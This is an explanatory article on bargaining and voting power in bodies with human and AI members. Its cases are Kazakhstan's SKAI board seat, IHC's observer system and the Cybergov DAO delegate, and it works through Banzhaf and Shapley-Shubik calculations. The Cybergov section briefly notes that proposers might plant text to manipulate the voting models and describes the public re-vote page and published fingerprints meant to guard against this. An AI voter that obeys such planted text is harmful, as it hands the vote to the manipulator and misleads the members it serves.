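# Bargaining and coalition formation in bodies combining human and AI members

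## What a mixed body is and the terms needed to analyse one

A mixed body is a committee, board, council or other voting group that has both human and AI members. Very few exist. Political scientists and economists developed the theory of committees for people, but it already has terms for most of what happens in a mixed body. A small invented example is enough to introduce them.

Suppose a company's board has six people and one AI system, each with one vote. A director proposes that the company build a new factory. Three of the people are for it and three are against.

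The board needs four votes to pass any motion, and this number is called the quota. A winning coalition is any set of members whose votes together reach the quota. If the AI member votes yes, it and the three human supporters form a minimal winning coalition, because losing any one of the four would defeat the motion. Five supporters would also form a winning coalition, but not a minimal one, because they could lose a member and still reach the quota.

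A member is pivotal when its vote changes the result, given how the others vote. When the people split three to three, the AI member is pivotal whichever way it votes. If it votes yes, it shares that position with each of the three human supporters, since any of them could have stopped the factory by switching. If the people had split four to two, the AI member's vote would not have changed the result.

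If the motion fails, the status quo stays in force, so no factory is built and the money stays in the bank. Under a fixed quota, an abstention helps the status quo as much as a vote against, so an AI member that is offline during the vote has in effect voted no. Six people without the AI member would need four votes for a majority, and seven members also need four. Adding the AI member therefore lets three people pass a motion with its help, but doesn't let it block a motion that four people support. If the quota were five, those four would need the vote of either the AI member or a fifth person.

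*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ, who says that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. She does not say that the AI had a vote.

The director who moved the motion is the proposer. With three votes secure, the proposer needs one more, from either the AI member or one of the three opponents. Offering a smaller factory or promising support on another matter might win one of them over. Mash, Gal and colleagues simplified this situation into a game in *How to Form Winning Coalitions in Mixed Human-Computer Settings*. A randomly chosen proposer names a winning coalition that includes itself and offers a division of 100 points among its members. If all of them accept, they receive their shares. If any member refuses, nobody receives any points, so the status quo is worth zero. The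 proposer may differ from the agenda setter, who decided that the board would vote on a new factory rather than on repairs to the old one.

The term "principal" has no close equivalent in the ordinary theory. It means whoever appoints, instructs or can alter the AI member, which might be the main shareholder, the supplier that runs the model, an employee with access to its instructions, or several of these at once. If the principal is one of the three directors who favour the factory, that director controls two votes, so the motion had four votes from the start and the three-to-three split was never real.

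### Why seats are a poor guide to power

It would be natural to measure a member's influence by its share of the votes. Mash and colleagues give a short example of why this fails. In a parliament of three parties, A and B have 50 seats each and C has 20, and a government needs 60. No party can govern alone. A and B together have 100 seats, A and C have 70, and so do B and C. Any two parties win, and in any two-party coalition both partners are pivotal. C has a sixth of the seats and exactly as much power as either of its larger rivals. (Sixty is only half of 120, so a strict majority would be 61, but nothing in the example depends on it.)

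If B drops from 50 seats to 20 and the quota stays at 60, A can still reach 70 with either partner, but B and C together have only 40, so nothing passes without A. C can no longer govern without A, even though its own seat count and the quota are unchanged.

Theorists define a member's voting power as how often it will be pivotal, and they have several competing formulas for it. Voting power depends on the member's own weight, the quota, and how votes are distributed among the other members. Knowing only that an AI member holds one seat in seven is therefore not enough to determine its voting power.

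### Four roles for an AI system

Most AI systems that boards use have no vote. The most limited role is advising a single member. Birchall reports that a director at one company that makes frequent acquisitions asks an AI system to argue against every deal. Such advice can change the discussion before anybody votes, and it may matter more than the limited role suggests. If four of the seven directors consult the same assistant and all follow its answer, that answer has enough votes to meet the quota, even though the assistant has no seat. Advice can also affect the agenda. Directors at Lloyds Banking Group reportedly use an AI agent for agenda planning as well as for analysis before meetings.

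An observer seat carries the right to speak or advise but not to vote. IHC (2024), an Abu Dhabi investment company, announced such a seat for an AI system called Aiden Insight on 26 February 2024, and the system attended its first board meeting that May. The whole board gets the same advice at the same time, so any effect on the discussion is at least visible to every member.

An AI delegate bargains or votes on behalf of a particular person or organisation. Cybergov, built by a developer who posts as Karim, combined three language models into one vote on the proposals of Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders decide on spending and rules. The Web3 Foundation delegated voting tokens to it in a programme round that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, according to Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices*. In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, his application to the programme, Karim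 set the rule that Cybergov would vote for or against a proposal only if at least two of the three models agreed, and would otherwise abstain.

A delegate raises questions of control and trust: whose wishes its vote expresses, and whether its promises bind its principal. Outsiders may also try to influence it. Karim foresaw that some proposers might write text to manipulate the models, and he opened a public page where anyone could ask for a second vote.

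Others want delegates on a much larger scale. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* describes a February 2026 proposal for personal agents, trained on their owners' past actions, to vote in DAOs. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is an online body whose members vote with tokens, usually one vote per token. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis* describes two pilots in 2026 of an AI system that applies shareholders' voting guidelines to the ballot in company elections. Both pilots ran alongside the existing process.

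Finally, an AI member holds a seat and votes in its own name, as SKAI does on the board of the Kazakh state fund Samruk-Kazyna, according to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025). Only this role raises all the formal questions: whether the law allows the seat, how much power it carries, what happens when a second AI system joins, and which voting rules would prevent AI members from outvoting human members.

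### What may set an AI member apart

The mathematics of quotas is the same for human and AI members, so any difference between them as committee members must come from how people build and run the AIs. There are four plausible sources of such a difference. Each has some human counterpart, and it is an open question whether any of them changes what a committee decides.

AI members can be copied, because whoever runs a model can run it again. Researchers have already filled a panel this way. In *HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people at graduate-student level and 70 AI agents voted, with equal weight, on lists of important scientific breakthroughs and questions. Another AI agent generated the 70, giving each its own specialism and background.

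Copies add votes only where the rules give each copy a vote. A company board has a fixed number of seats, and in a DAO a second copy of a delegate adds no votes unless someone gives it tokens. Copying might matter more in bargaining. A member with access to the same model as an AI member could try offers on a private copy until one worked, then make that offer in the meeting. Some executives already build digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions, according to Birchall, but a copy of an AI member could be much closer to the original than a replica is to a person. An experiment could test whether offers rehearsed this way succeed more often.

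A principal can also alter an AI member between meetings. Karim expected to replace older models with better ones as they appeared, and invited the public to suggest changes to the instructions. He conceded that he could forge the material the models read, but argued that he could not do so undetected, because the system published digital fingerprints of its inputs and outputs with each vote. Human directors also take instructions, and shareholders can remove them, so the difference may be in how quickly and visibly the change happens. This affects deals most directly, because a promise of support next month is worth less if someone can rewrite the member that made it. Researchers can measure whether human colleagues discount such promises.

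Two AI members may also run on the same model. All the AI voters in the study by Zhao and colleagues ran on GPT-5, whatever their specialism. In its second round, ten professors had votes of weight 7 and 30 AI agents had votes of weight 1, which gave the professors 70 per cent of the total weight. One candidate question, on common standards for evaluating AI, received seven votes from the professors and none from the agents. The agents may have shared a blind spot, but the same result would occur if 30 independent voters had each found ten better candidates, and a single item cannot distinguish the two explanations. A more useful test would compare agreement among members on one model with agreement among members on different models, and among people, over the same ballot.

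The last candidate is the lack of a personal stake. An AI member draws no fee and has no career to protect, and McEnteggart points out that the law cannot hold a bot personally responsible. Bribes and threats that work on a director might therefore not work on an AI member. But its principal has interests, and its designers can give it an aim. Mash and colleagues built a software agent that had no use for money, but they programmed it to pick whichever division gave it the highest expected number of points. An AI member with no stake of its own may therefore not be neutral or generous, and an analyst would want to know whether its votes follow the interests of whoever controls it.

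### How much evidence there is, and of what kind

Real bodies supply the least evidence. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but that this remains "very uncommon". Much of the public record on the named cases comes from the people who set them up. For example, IHC's own press release, published by Zawya as *IHC's Aiden Insight sets a new benchmark*, credits the system with enabling well-informed decisions at its first meeting, on 6 May 2024. DAOs are real bodies too, but according to *DAO-AI* (2025), turnout frequently falls well below 10 per cent of eligible members, and a few large token holders often dominate the outcome. A DAO's voting record may therefore reveal little about how most of its members would treat an AI delegate.

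Survey data covers intentions more than votes. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of directors are reviewing which board decisions should stay with humans, and that nearly half of public companies have yet to formally enable AI in board work. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards and conducted the survey behind the first figure. Legal research is also at an early stage. *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) describes research on AI in the governance and finance of businesses as "just emerging".

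Experiments are more common, but many of them don't test bargaining. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) pooled answers from people and GPT-4o on an emotion-recognition test and took the most common answer as the group's choice. Its mixed crowds were 90 per cent human, and it counted repeated runs of the model as separate voters. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) combined independent decisions by people and AI systems. The result was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a human majority vote and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions. Both studies measured how often a group gets the right answer, but a board dividing a budget usually has no right answer to find. Members also made no offers to each other in either procedure.

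The game that Mash and colleagues designed includes offers and refusals. They first collected data from 111 software-engineering students, who played in groups of five with unequal voting weights, and then recruited 32 more people for games in which some groups included a software agent. Small cash bonuses depended on the points. This is real bargaining between people and a machine, but the players were strangers who had nothing to discuss except how to divide the points and would not meet again to return a favour.

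Much of the analysis therefore has to rely on models. Some of their results, such as the arithmetic of the seven-seat board, hold for any members once the quota and the votes are fixed. Predicting which coalition will form also requires assumptions about each member's preferences, what it expects of the others, and whether it keeps its word. Human committees have long records against which to check such assumptions, but so far only a few AI members have held seats, most of them recently, and their sponsors wrote most of the accounts.

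## How an AI system gets a seat and casts a vote

SKAI, the AI member on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, is the easiest case to follow from appointment to recorded vote. The fund owns stakes in some of the country's largest energy, mining, transport and telecoms companies and has $96 billion in assets, according to Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna as Tokayev Calls for Major Reform*. Public documents show who appointed SKAI and who owns the model it runs on, but it is much less clear how its output becomes a vote.

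### The appointment

The government of Kazakhstan is the sole shareholder of the fund Samruk-Kazyna. It appoints the directors and can end their terms early, according to *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of the draft listing document that the fund's railway subsidiary filed in Hong Kong in 2026. SKAI joined the board on 26 September 2025, the day after an assistant to the president left it, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of the fund's 2025 annual report.

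Samruk-Kazyna called SKAI a "digital independent member" of its board when it presented the system publicly on 2 October. The lawyer Ospanov (2025) notes in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that the fund's notice to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange also described SKAI as an independent director. An independent director should have no tie to the company or its owner that could affect their judgement. The fund's later reports do not give SKAI this title. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a chapter of its sustainability report, counts eight members, four of them independent, and all four are people. The chapter lists SKAI only as a member.

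The original label would be hard to defend because a government ministry owns SKAI's underlying model, and the system runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. The fund's rules require a director with a conflict of interest to declare it and not vote on the matter. If the board were deciding whether to sell part of Kazakhtelecom, someone would have to work out whether SKAI had a conflict and, if so, declare it on SKAI's behalf.

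The label also matters in practice because only independent directors may sit on the fund's audit committee. At the end of 2025, SKAI sat on neither that committee nor the one for nominations and pay. Committees examine questions and make recommendations before the board votes, so SKAI may vote on proposals that other directors have already shaped.

### From the board papers to a vote

SKAI is built on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the model, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a report on a government briefing by the fund's managing director for digitalisation, who also said that the system does not use the open internet. The fund builds the rest of SKAI. In the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, describes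 SKAI as a corporate AI ecosystem that the fund is developing. A portfolio company supplies the computers, and the fund decides how to use them and the model.

Somebody also has to choose what SKAI reads. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) reports that SKAI has received the material on every question the board has considered since 2008, and that it follows the laws and regulations of Kazakhstan. The document does not specify what instructions SKAI receives for a particular vote. The choice of material could matter because a model that has seen 17 years of board decisions may learn mainly what this board tends to approve, and then recommend similar proposals.

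Current figures come from the companies the board oversees. Profit.kz reports in *Қазақстанда ЖИ-шешімдерді өндірістік процестерге белсенді енгізуде* that one module, SKAI Data, gives real-time access to production and financial indicators, and that four portfolio companies had already connected to it when Zhakupov described it to the government. He also said the fund would merge its AI assistants for seven areas of work, including procurement, finance and legal support, into a single SKAI assistant. This assistant and the board member share a name but may not be the same software. If they are, the fund's managers maintain and supply one of the directors whose job is to supervise them.

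SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chaired the meeting, which reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. When Bektenov brought up support for domestic producers, SKAI reported that purchases from them had risen by 75 per cent in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and estimated that the fund would go well beyond its procurement plan. After the meeting, management was told to do more for domestic producers. SKAI's figures may have contributed to that instruction, but it is poor evidence of SKAI's influence, because Bektenov had raised the subject himself and the president already had a policy on it.

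Samruk-Kazyna's account of the meeting describes SKAI as a member with voting rights but gives no vote count. The claim that SKAI used those rights comes from the chief executive, who said, according to Birchall, that it "voted on all the items". Two weeks earlier, IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* had said that SKAI would attend the session "under a testing regime". Such a test could record SKAI's votes without counting them, so the chief executive's remark does not establish whether they counted.

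The closest thing to a voting record comes from the January 2026 briefing. The managing director said that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items, and that it gave an opinion on each item and based its decision on that opinion. It had voted in favour of practically all of them, as had the other members. That implies between 18 and 42 votes in total. According to the annual report, SKAI also attended six meetings, out of the seven held after its election.

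The fund's board decides by simple majority, so SKAI's vote made no difference whenever all the other members voted in favour. The managing director did not identify the few votes that "practically all" leaves out. In those, SKAI may have opposed something that every person supported, which would show that it can disagree, or the people may have been divided, in which case its vote might have decided the result. An item-by-item list would settle this and help to show whether SKAI assesses proposals or mostly approves whatever reaches the board. The human directors' near-unanimity raises the same doubt about them, though boards often settle their differences before a formal vote.

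A language model produces text, so a person or a program has to record its opinion as a vote for, a vote against or an abstention. Suppose the board is voting on whether to buy a company at its present price, and SKAI's opinion is that the fund should buy it if the seller lowers the price by a tenth. One secretary might record this as support with a comment and another as opposition. Asking the system to finish with a single word would remove the ambiguity, but whoever words the question would then decide which answers are available. Cybergov, the AI delegate on the Polkadot network, had a published two-out-of-three rule for this step. The fund's descriptions of SKAI contain no comparable rule.

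### Absentee ballots

At in-person meetings, directors can see SKAI take part. Its avatar is a woman in clothes with national patterns, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, although its Kazakh speech module was still unfinished in January 2026. But the board holds most of its votes at absentee meetings, in which members send in ballots. In 2025, 16 of its 21 meetings were absentee.

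A ballot must be signed, and Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's. Kazakh company law forbids directors to delegate their role, yet he argues that people must upload SKAI's documents, set up its participation and sign its absentee ballots, and that a court might regard some of this as delegation. He infers this from what the software can and cannot do, and does not claim to have seen how the fund handles its ballots. An employee might copy SKAI's answer onto the ballot and sign it, which is clerical work, or might treat the answer as advice and then decide how to vote. The signed ballot would look the same in both cases, so only a record of SKAI's output made before the signature could distinguish them.

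An AI member's ballot can matter even when the vote is not close. An absentee decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time to form a quorum, meaning here the minimum number of members who must take part. Suppose a board has seven people and one AI member, and its rules require more than half of the members to take part, which means five ballots. Four people and the AI member return theirs, all in favour. If a court later rejects the AI member's ballot but still counts its seat, only four of eight members took part, so the decision fails even though every vote was in favour. If the court finds that the AI system was never a member, the board had seven members, so four ballots are enough and the decision stands.

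SKAI missed one meeting, and the annual report attributes all absences to "objective reasons". Illness or travel could explain a human director's absence, but SKAI's could have been due to a technical fault, a conflict of interest or a ballot that nobody was willing to sign. Some person probably decided, or accepted, that SKAI would not take part. A principal who can keep an AI member out of a meeting has some power over the result without changing its instructions.

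### Must a director be human?

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person (a human, not a company or other legal entity) to be a director. The Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders (QAMS) asked the fund how SKAI's appointment fitted this rule. In its written reply, the fund relied on a separate law that applies only to Samruk-Kazyna, under which the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder, the government. The fund seems to be arguing that this law lets the government elect any member it chooses, human or not.

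Ospanov finds this unpersuasive because the provision covers only who elects the directors, not who is eligible. The special law also keeps general company law in force except where it provides otherwise, and it has no rule on eligibility. He adds that the fund's reading would let the government elect a company as a director too, which Kazakhstan's general company law does not permit.

The country's financial regulator reached a firmer conclusion. In a letter that QAMS published and TASS reported on 15 January 2026, it described the natural-person rule as mandatory for all joint-stock companies, whoever owns them and whether or not the state has a share. It also objected to the idea of SKAI as an independent director, since that status presupposes a human being with professional judgement and personal and fiduciary responsibility. (A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another's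 interest, as directors must for their company.)

The critics have the better argument on the text of the law, but it has had little visible effect, partly because of the rules on who may go to court. According to Ospanov, a director can challenge a board decision only after missing the meeting or voting against, and a shareholder can do so only if the decision harms the shareholder's interests or the company's. Directors who vote in favour, as almost all reportedly do, therefore cannot challenge the result under that provision, and the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. QAMS represents minority shareholders, and the fund has none, though QAMS did ask the prosecutor general's office for a legal assessment.

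Outsiders could still lose money if a court annulled a board decision because SKAI took part in it. The fund's board approves large bond issues and the purchase or sale of stakes of 10 per cent or more in other companies, so Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case of annulment. It is unusual for one seat to prompt such a precaution, especially if its vote has never changed a result.

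In the Hong Kong document, the fund's board consists of the prime minister, the chief executive, four independent directors and SKAI, "an additional member on a pilot basis". The pilot's stated purpose is to increase transparency and improve decisions. The word "pilot" suggests that the seat is temporary, but the regulator's objection would apply even to a director appointed for a single meeting. Official counts of the board have also differed. After a director left in March 2026, Kazinform's *ەربولات دوسايەۆ «سامۇرىق-قازىنا» ديرەكتورلار كەڭەسىنەن شىعارىلدى* (2026) cited an official filing that the board had six people, and named all six without mentioning SKAI. This may only be because the count covered people. In August, the fund's own web page, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, still included SKAI.

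Interfax's *В Казахстане скоро назначат нового главу госфонда "Самрук-Казына"* reports that the security service detained Zhakupov on suspicion of corruption in November 2026 and that a court ordered his arrest. It reports no conviction. On 1 December the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek to replace him. The same day, Kemelova reports, President Tokayev criticised ineffective boards of directors and gave the government a month to prepare reforms of the fund. The new management inherits whatever control the old one had over SKAI's documents and instructions. A human director would also have to work with a new chief executive, but the chief executive's staff could not directly change how that director makes decisions.

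### Observer seats and AI delegates

Most of these legal problems disappear if the system has no vote. Aiden Insight, developed by the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, is an AI observer on the board of IHC, an investment company in the same city. It follows board discussions as they happen, identifies their main themes and offers data and recommendations. An observer does not vote and should not count towards a quorum, so the board can ignore Aiden or switch it off without risking the validity of a decision. But G42 and IHC still have to decide what the system reads and how it frames its advice. The principal can still influence the board through that advice, so losing the vote may matter little if the board is seldom divided.

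The government of the United Arab Emirates plans to use this arrangement on a much larger scale. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies, from January 2026. The announcement gave the system no vote, and it is evidence only of what the government intended. If one system does advise all these bodies, its designers could affect many decisions at once without having a vote in any of the bodies.

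AI delegates in DAOs have nearly the opposite arrangement, a vote without a seat. Cybergov did not have to be elected to a board. Its voting weight depended on how many tokens the Web3 Foundation had delegated to it and on Polkadot's rules for weighting them. A natural-person rule does not prevent an AI delegate from voting either, because a blockchain network accepts any vote with a valid digital signature and cannot check whether a person or a model chose it. This creates a version of SKAI's absentee-ballot problem, because anyone who holds the signing key can vote, whatever the models recommended.

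Cybergov's developer, Karim, chose the models and wrote the first instructions, so he was a principal much as the managers of Samruk-Kazyna are. The Web3 Foundation was another, because it could take its tokens back. The important difference is that Karim published digital fingerprints, so anyone who suspected him of steering a vote would at least have had something to examine. Samruk-Kazyna could do the same for SKAI, though it would have to keep confidential board papers out of the public record, perhaps by letting an auditor check them.

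### The case for artificial fiduciaries

In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), which Heminway reviews, the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li argues that the law should change to allow AI directors. Li starts from familiar complaints about human boards: directors may pursue their own interests at the shareholders' expense, nominally independent directors may not be independent in practice, and some boards are much better than others. She thinks an AI system could help with these problems as an independent director. Companies would train it on past decisions, and it would always be in a minority on the board. She places it somewhere between a human fiduciary and a tool.

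Li accepts that this would need new legislation. Legislators would have to repeal the natural-person rule, and she suggests replacing it with a minimum number of human directors. Statutes would also set term limits and voting rights for AI directors and let shareholders sue them. For an AI director to meet the duty of loyalty, the people who write its code and enter its data would need to be impartial, and the data would need to come from varied sources. SKAI would have difficulty meeting the last condition, since its data seems to come mainly from the fund's own archives and companies.

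Liability is the most serious objection to the proposal. Fear of losing money and reputation is supposed to keep human directors careful, and a system has neither to lose. Li's right to sue would not help much by itself, because a shareholder who won would find no assets to collect. Other directors may also be unable to avoid liability by relying on the system. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, directors in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, may rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts. But the rule is meant for reliance on people, and an AI system is not a person who can exercise professional judgement or accept responsibility. Directors therefore have to rely on humans who have checked the system's output.

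The firm that supplies an AI director could carry the liability for its votes. Li draws on an earlier proposal by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson to let firms provide board services. A firm can hold assets, buy insurance and pay damages, so the shareholders could sue a party able to pay. But the supplier would then want a say in the votes, and would probably prefer cautious ones. It might instruct the system to abstain whenever a decision looked likely to end in court, which under a fixed quota helps the status quo. Making the supplier liable would therefore strengthen a principal whose interests differ from the shareholders'. The same is true of an insurer, which could refuse cover unless the system followed certain rules.

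Li also considers worries that are less about law, such as hidden bias and human directors deferring too much to the system. Heminway remains unconvinced that boards should appoint AI colleagues, and thinks many questions are still open. Even Pippa Begg, the chief executive of Board Intelligence, told Birchall that a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap". Some lawmakers may go further than Li. According to Heminway, Delaware has announced plans to recognise an "Artificial Intelligence Company", a legal entity directed by AI instead of people. Its board would not be a mixed body, but the law would still have to settle who pays when a decision goes wrong.

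### Who controls the vote

A director who wants a human colleague's support has to persuade that colleague or offer something in return. With SKAI, a director could approach several other people who can influence its vote. The government could replace it or, presumably, have its instructions changed. The fund's managers could supply different figures, and the employee who loads the board papers could leave one out. None of the sources reports that anyone has done this. The ministry might also change SKAI's votes accidentally by releasing a new version of the model for reasons unrelated to the fund.

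How much control a principal has depends on the instructions. An instruction to vote for items one to four makes the AI member a proxy and gives its principal an extra vote. If four independent directors oppose three other board members, that vote could turn the three members' defeat into a tie. An instruction to favour projects that buy from domestic producers is looser. The principal will usually get the intended result, but the system may read the evidence on a particular project differently from the principal, and a clever proposer can describe almost any project as good for domestic producers.

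The kind of instruction an AI member follows affects what its principal can offer in a bargain. With a proxy, a minister or chief executive can promise two votes in exchange for a colleague's support and be sure of delivering both. With the looser kind of instruction, the second vote is only probable, so a careful colleague would offer less in return. Directors who know which kind applies can judge how much such an offer is worth. Otherwise, they may negotiate in good faith with an AI member whose vote its principal has already promised to somebody else.

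## How much voting power one AI seat has

Controlling an AI member's vote matters only if that vote might change the result. Game theorists have two standard ways to estimate how often a vote will do so, and both use only the quota and the number of votes each member holds. On a small board, an AI seat can have as much power as a human director's seat, and a director who controls it can have twice as much power as before.

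### Two ways to count pivotal votes

The Banzhaf measure starts from the ways in which the other members could vote. Each of them can vote yes or no, so in a body of n members there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible patterns. A member's Banzhaf measure is the share of those patterns in which its own vote decides the result. Let S be the set of other members who vote yes, and let v(S) be 1 if S reaches the quota and 0 if it does not. For member i, Mash and colleagues give the formula

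βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every possible S. The expression in square brackets is 1 when S loses without i and wins with i. Otherwise it is 0.

For the Shapley-Shubik index, imagine instead that the members join a coalition one at a time. The member whose arrival brings the coalition up to the quota is pivotal for that ordering. There are n! possible orderings (n! means n × (n−1) × … × 1), and the index is the share of them in which member i is pivotal:

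φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of members who come before i, and the sum runs over all the orderings.

Mash and colleagues apply both formulas to three members with weights of 8, 2 and 3 and a quota of 10. The large member needs a yes vote from either small member to reach the quota. The small members can vote in four ways, and the large member is pivotal in the three where at least one votes yes, so its Banzhaf measure is 3/4. Each small member is pivotal only when the large member votes yes and the other small member votes no, which gives 1/4. Of the six orderings, the large member is pivotal in the four where it comes second or third. When it comes first, whoever comes second is pivotal. The Shapley-Shubik indices are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. On both measures, the member with weight 3 has the same power as the member with weight 2.

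The Shapley-Shubik indices add up to 1, because every ordering has exactly one pivotal member. The Banzhaf measures add up to 5/4 here, and in other games they have other totals, because several members can be pivotal in the same vote. It is therefore natural to read the Banzhaf measure as a member's chance of making a difference, and the Shapley-Shubik index as its share of a fixed amount of power. (A third formula, the Deegan-Packel index, counts only minimal winning coalitions.)

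### Boards of six, seven and eight

Samruk-Kazyna's board varied between six and eight members within a few months. It had six after a director left in September 2025, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). SKAI then became the seventh member, and a new director became the eighth in December. After that director left in March 2026, a KASE notice with the same title (2026) gave the total as seven, which is correct only if it includes SKAI. Another director joined in April.

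Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies gives every director one vote. A motion needs a simple majority of the directors attending, unless the company's charter sets a different rule. In its annual report, Samruk-Kazyna describes its rule only as a simple majority and does not say whether absent members count. If everyone attends, a motion needs four votes on a board of six or seven and five on a board of eight either way.

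Adding SKAI to the six-person board left each director's Banzhaf measure at 0.3125. Passing a motion takes four votes with or without SKAI. Before SKAI joined, a director was pivotal when exactly three of the other five voted yes, which is true of 10 of the 32 voting patterns. With SKAI on the board, a director is pivotal in 20 of 64 patterns. In ten of these, three of the other five people vote yes and SKAI votes no. In the other ten, two of the five vote yes and SKAI adds a third vote. SKAI's own measure is the same, at 20 out of 64.

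The new seat can have this much power without reducing anyone else's because it removes ties. If each vote is equally likely to be yes or no, six people split evenly in 20 of the 64 possible voting patterns. Tied motions fail, so motions pass in only 22 patterns. With a seventh vote there are no ties, and motions pass in exactly half of the patterns. Game theorists call a voting rule "strong" if the members outside any losing coalition always form a winning one (UPC lecture slides, *More on weighthed voting games*, 2025). The board meets this condition with seven members but not with six.

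The people do lose some power to block motions. Three opponents could stop any motion on the board of six, but the board of seven requires four. The Banzhaf measure does not show this loss because each person also gains new chances to get a motion passed. Each person's Shapley-Shubik index falls from 1/6 to 1/7, but that is because a fixed total is now split among seven members.

An eighth member makes ties possible again and raises the quota to five. Each member is then pivotal when exactly four of the other seven vote yes, which happens in 35 of 128 voting patterns, giving a Banzhaf measure of 0.273. How much an AI seat reduces each human member's voting power therefore depends on how many human members there are. Six people each keep the same Banzhaf measure when an AI member joins them, while seven people each drop from 0.3125 to 0.273.

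These figures assume that everyone votes. The director who joined in December 2025 attended none of the three meetings held before the end of the year, so at most seven of the eight members voted. If a decision needs a majority of those attending, seven voters need four votes and each has a measure of 0.3125. If it needs a majority of all eight members, the seven need five votes and each voter's measure falls to 15 out of 64, or 0.234.

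The government could also take away SKAI's vote and still comply with the law that governs the fund, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2012). An amendment of January 2026 requires the board to use an AI system in its work, but the law doesn't mention a seat or a vote for it. An observer seat would probably meet the requirement. On a board of eight, the seven people would then each return to a voting power of 0.3125.

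### If the chair breaks ties

Kazakh company law allows a charter to give the chair a casting vote to break ties. The prime minister chairs Samruk-Kazyna's board. The fund does not mention a casting vote in its published descriptions of the board's voting rule, but the possibility matters a good deal because a board of eight can split evenly.

A casting vote has the same effect as giving the chair a second ordinary vote, which would make nine votes in total with a quota of five. The chair would be pivotal whenever three or four of the other seven members voted yes, which happens in 70 of the 128 possible voting patterns (0.547). Each of the other members would be pivotal in 30 of 128 (0.234). The casting vote would double the chair's power and reduce each other member's by about a seventh.

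Suppose that the board's four independent directors oppose a motion, and that the prime minister, the president's assistant, the fund's chief executive and SKAI support it. The vote is tied at four to four, so the motion fails unless there is a casting vote to pass it. SKAI's vote matters even without a casting vote, because its seat raises the number of votes needed to pass a motion from four to five. The four independent directors could pass their own motion on a board of seven, but on a board of eight they need another vote, so SKAI can help to block them. There is no evidence that the board has ever divided this way.

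### If the AI member always votes with the chair

If the chair of the board of seven has no casting vote but controls the AI member, the two always vote the same way and together hold two of the seven votes. The pair is pivotal when two or three of the other five members vote yes, which happens in 20 of the 32 ways those five can vote, or 0.625. The voting power of each of the other five members falls from 0.3125 to 0.25.

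The chair's measure has doubled, rising by the AI seat's own measure of 0.3125. Whenever one member takes control of another's vote, the increase equals the other member's measure, whatever the weights and the quota. Changing both votes from no to yes is the same as changing one and then the other, so the pair's chance of changing the result is the sum of the two separate chances. The AI seat's formal power has passed to its principal, and a principal without a seat can gain it too. If the ministry that owns SKAI's model could dictate SKAI's votes, the ministry would have a measure of 0.3125 without being on the board.

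The other five directors lose power because the chair's vote and the AI member's vote no longer cancel each other out. When the AI voted separately, it opposed the chair in half of the voting patterns, which often left the decision to the other directors. Directors who don't know that the chair controls the AI will overestimate their own power and underestimate the chair's.

A loyal AI seat on a board of seven also gives the chair the same power as a casting vote on a board of six. In both cases the chair has two votes out of seven and needs four to win. But a casting vote has to be in the charter, where directors and investors can see it, whereas an instruction to an AI member can stay private. Shareholders who would refuse to give the chair a casting vote might therefore approve an AI seat without noticing that it has the same effect.

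The following figures are calculated assuming that every member attends and that decisions need a simple majority of all members. Where the AI votes with the chair, the chair's figure includes the AI's vote.

| Board | Chair, Banzhaf | Each other member, Banzhaf | Chair, Shapley-Shubik | Each other member, Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Six people, chair breaks ties | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
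| Six people and an AI that votes separately | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Six people and an AI that votes with the chair | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Eight members | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Eight members, chair breaks ties | 0.547 | 0.234 | 0.250 | 0.107 |
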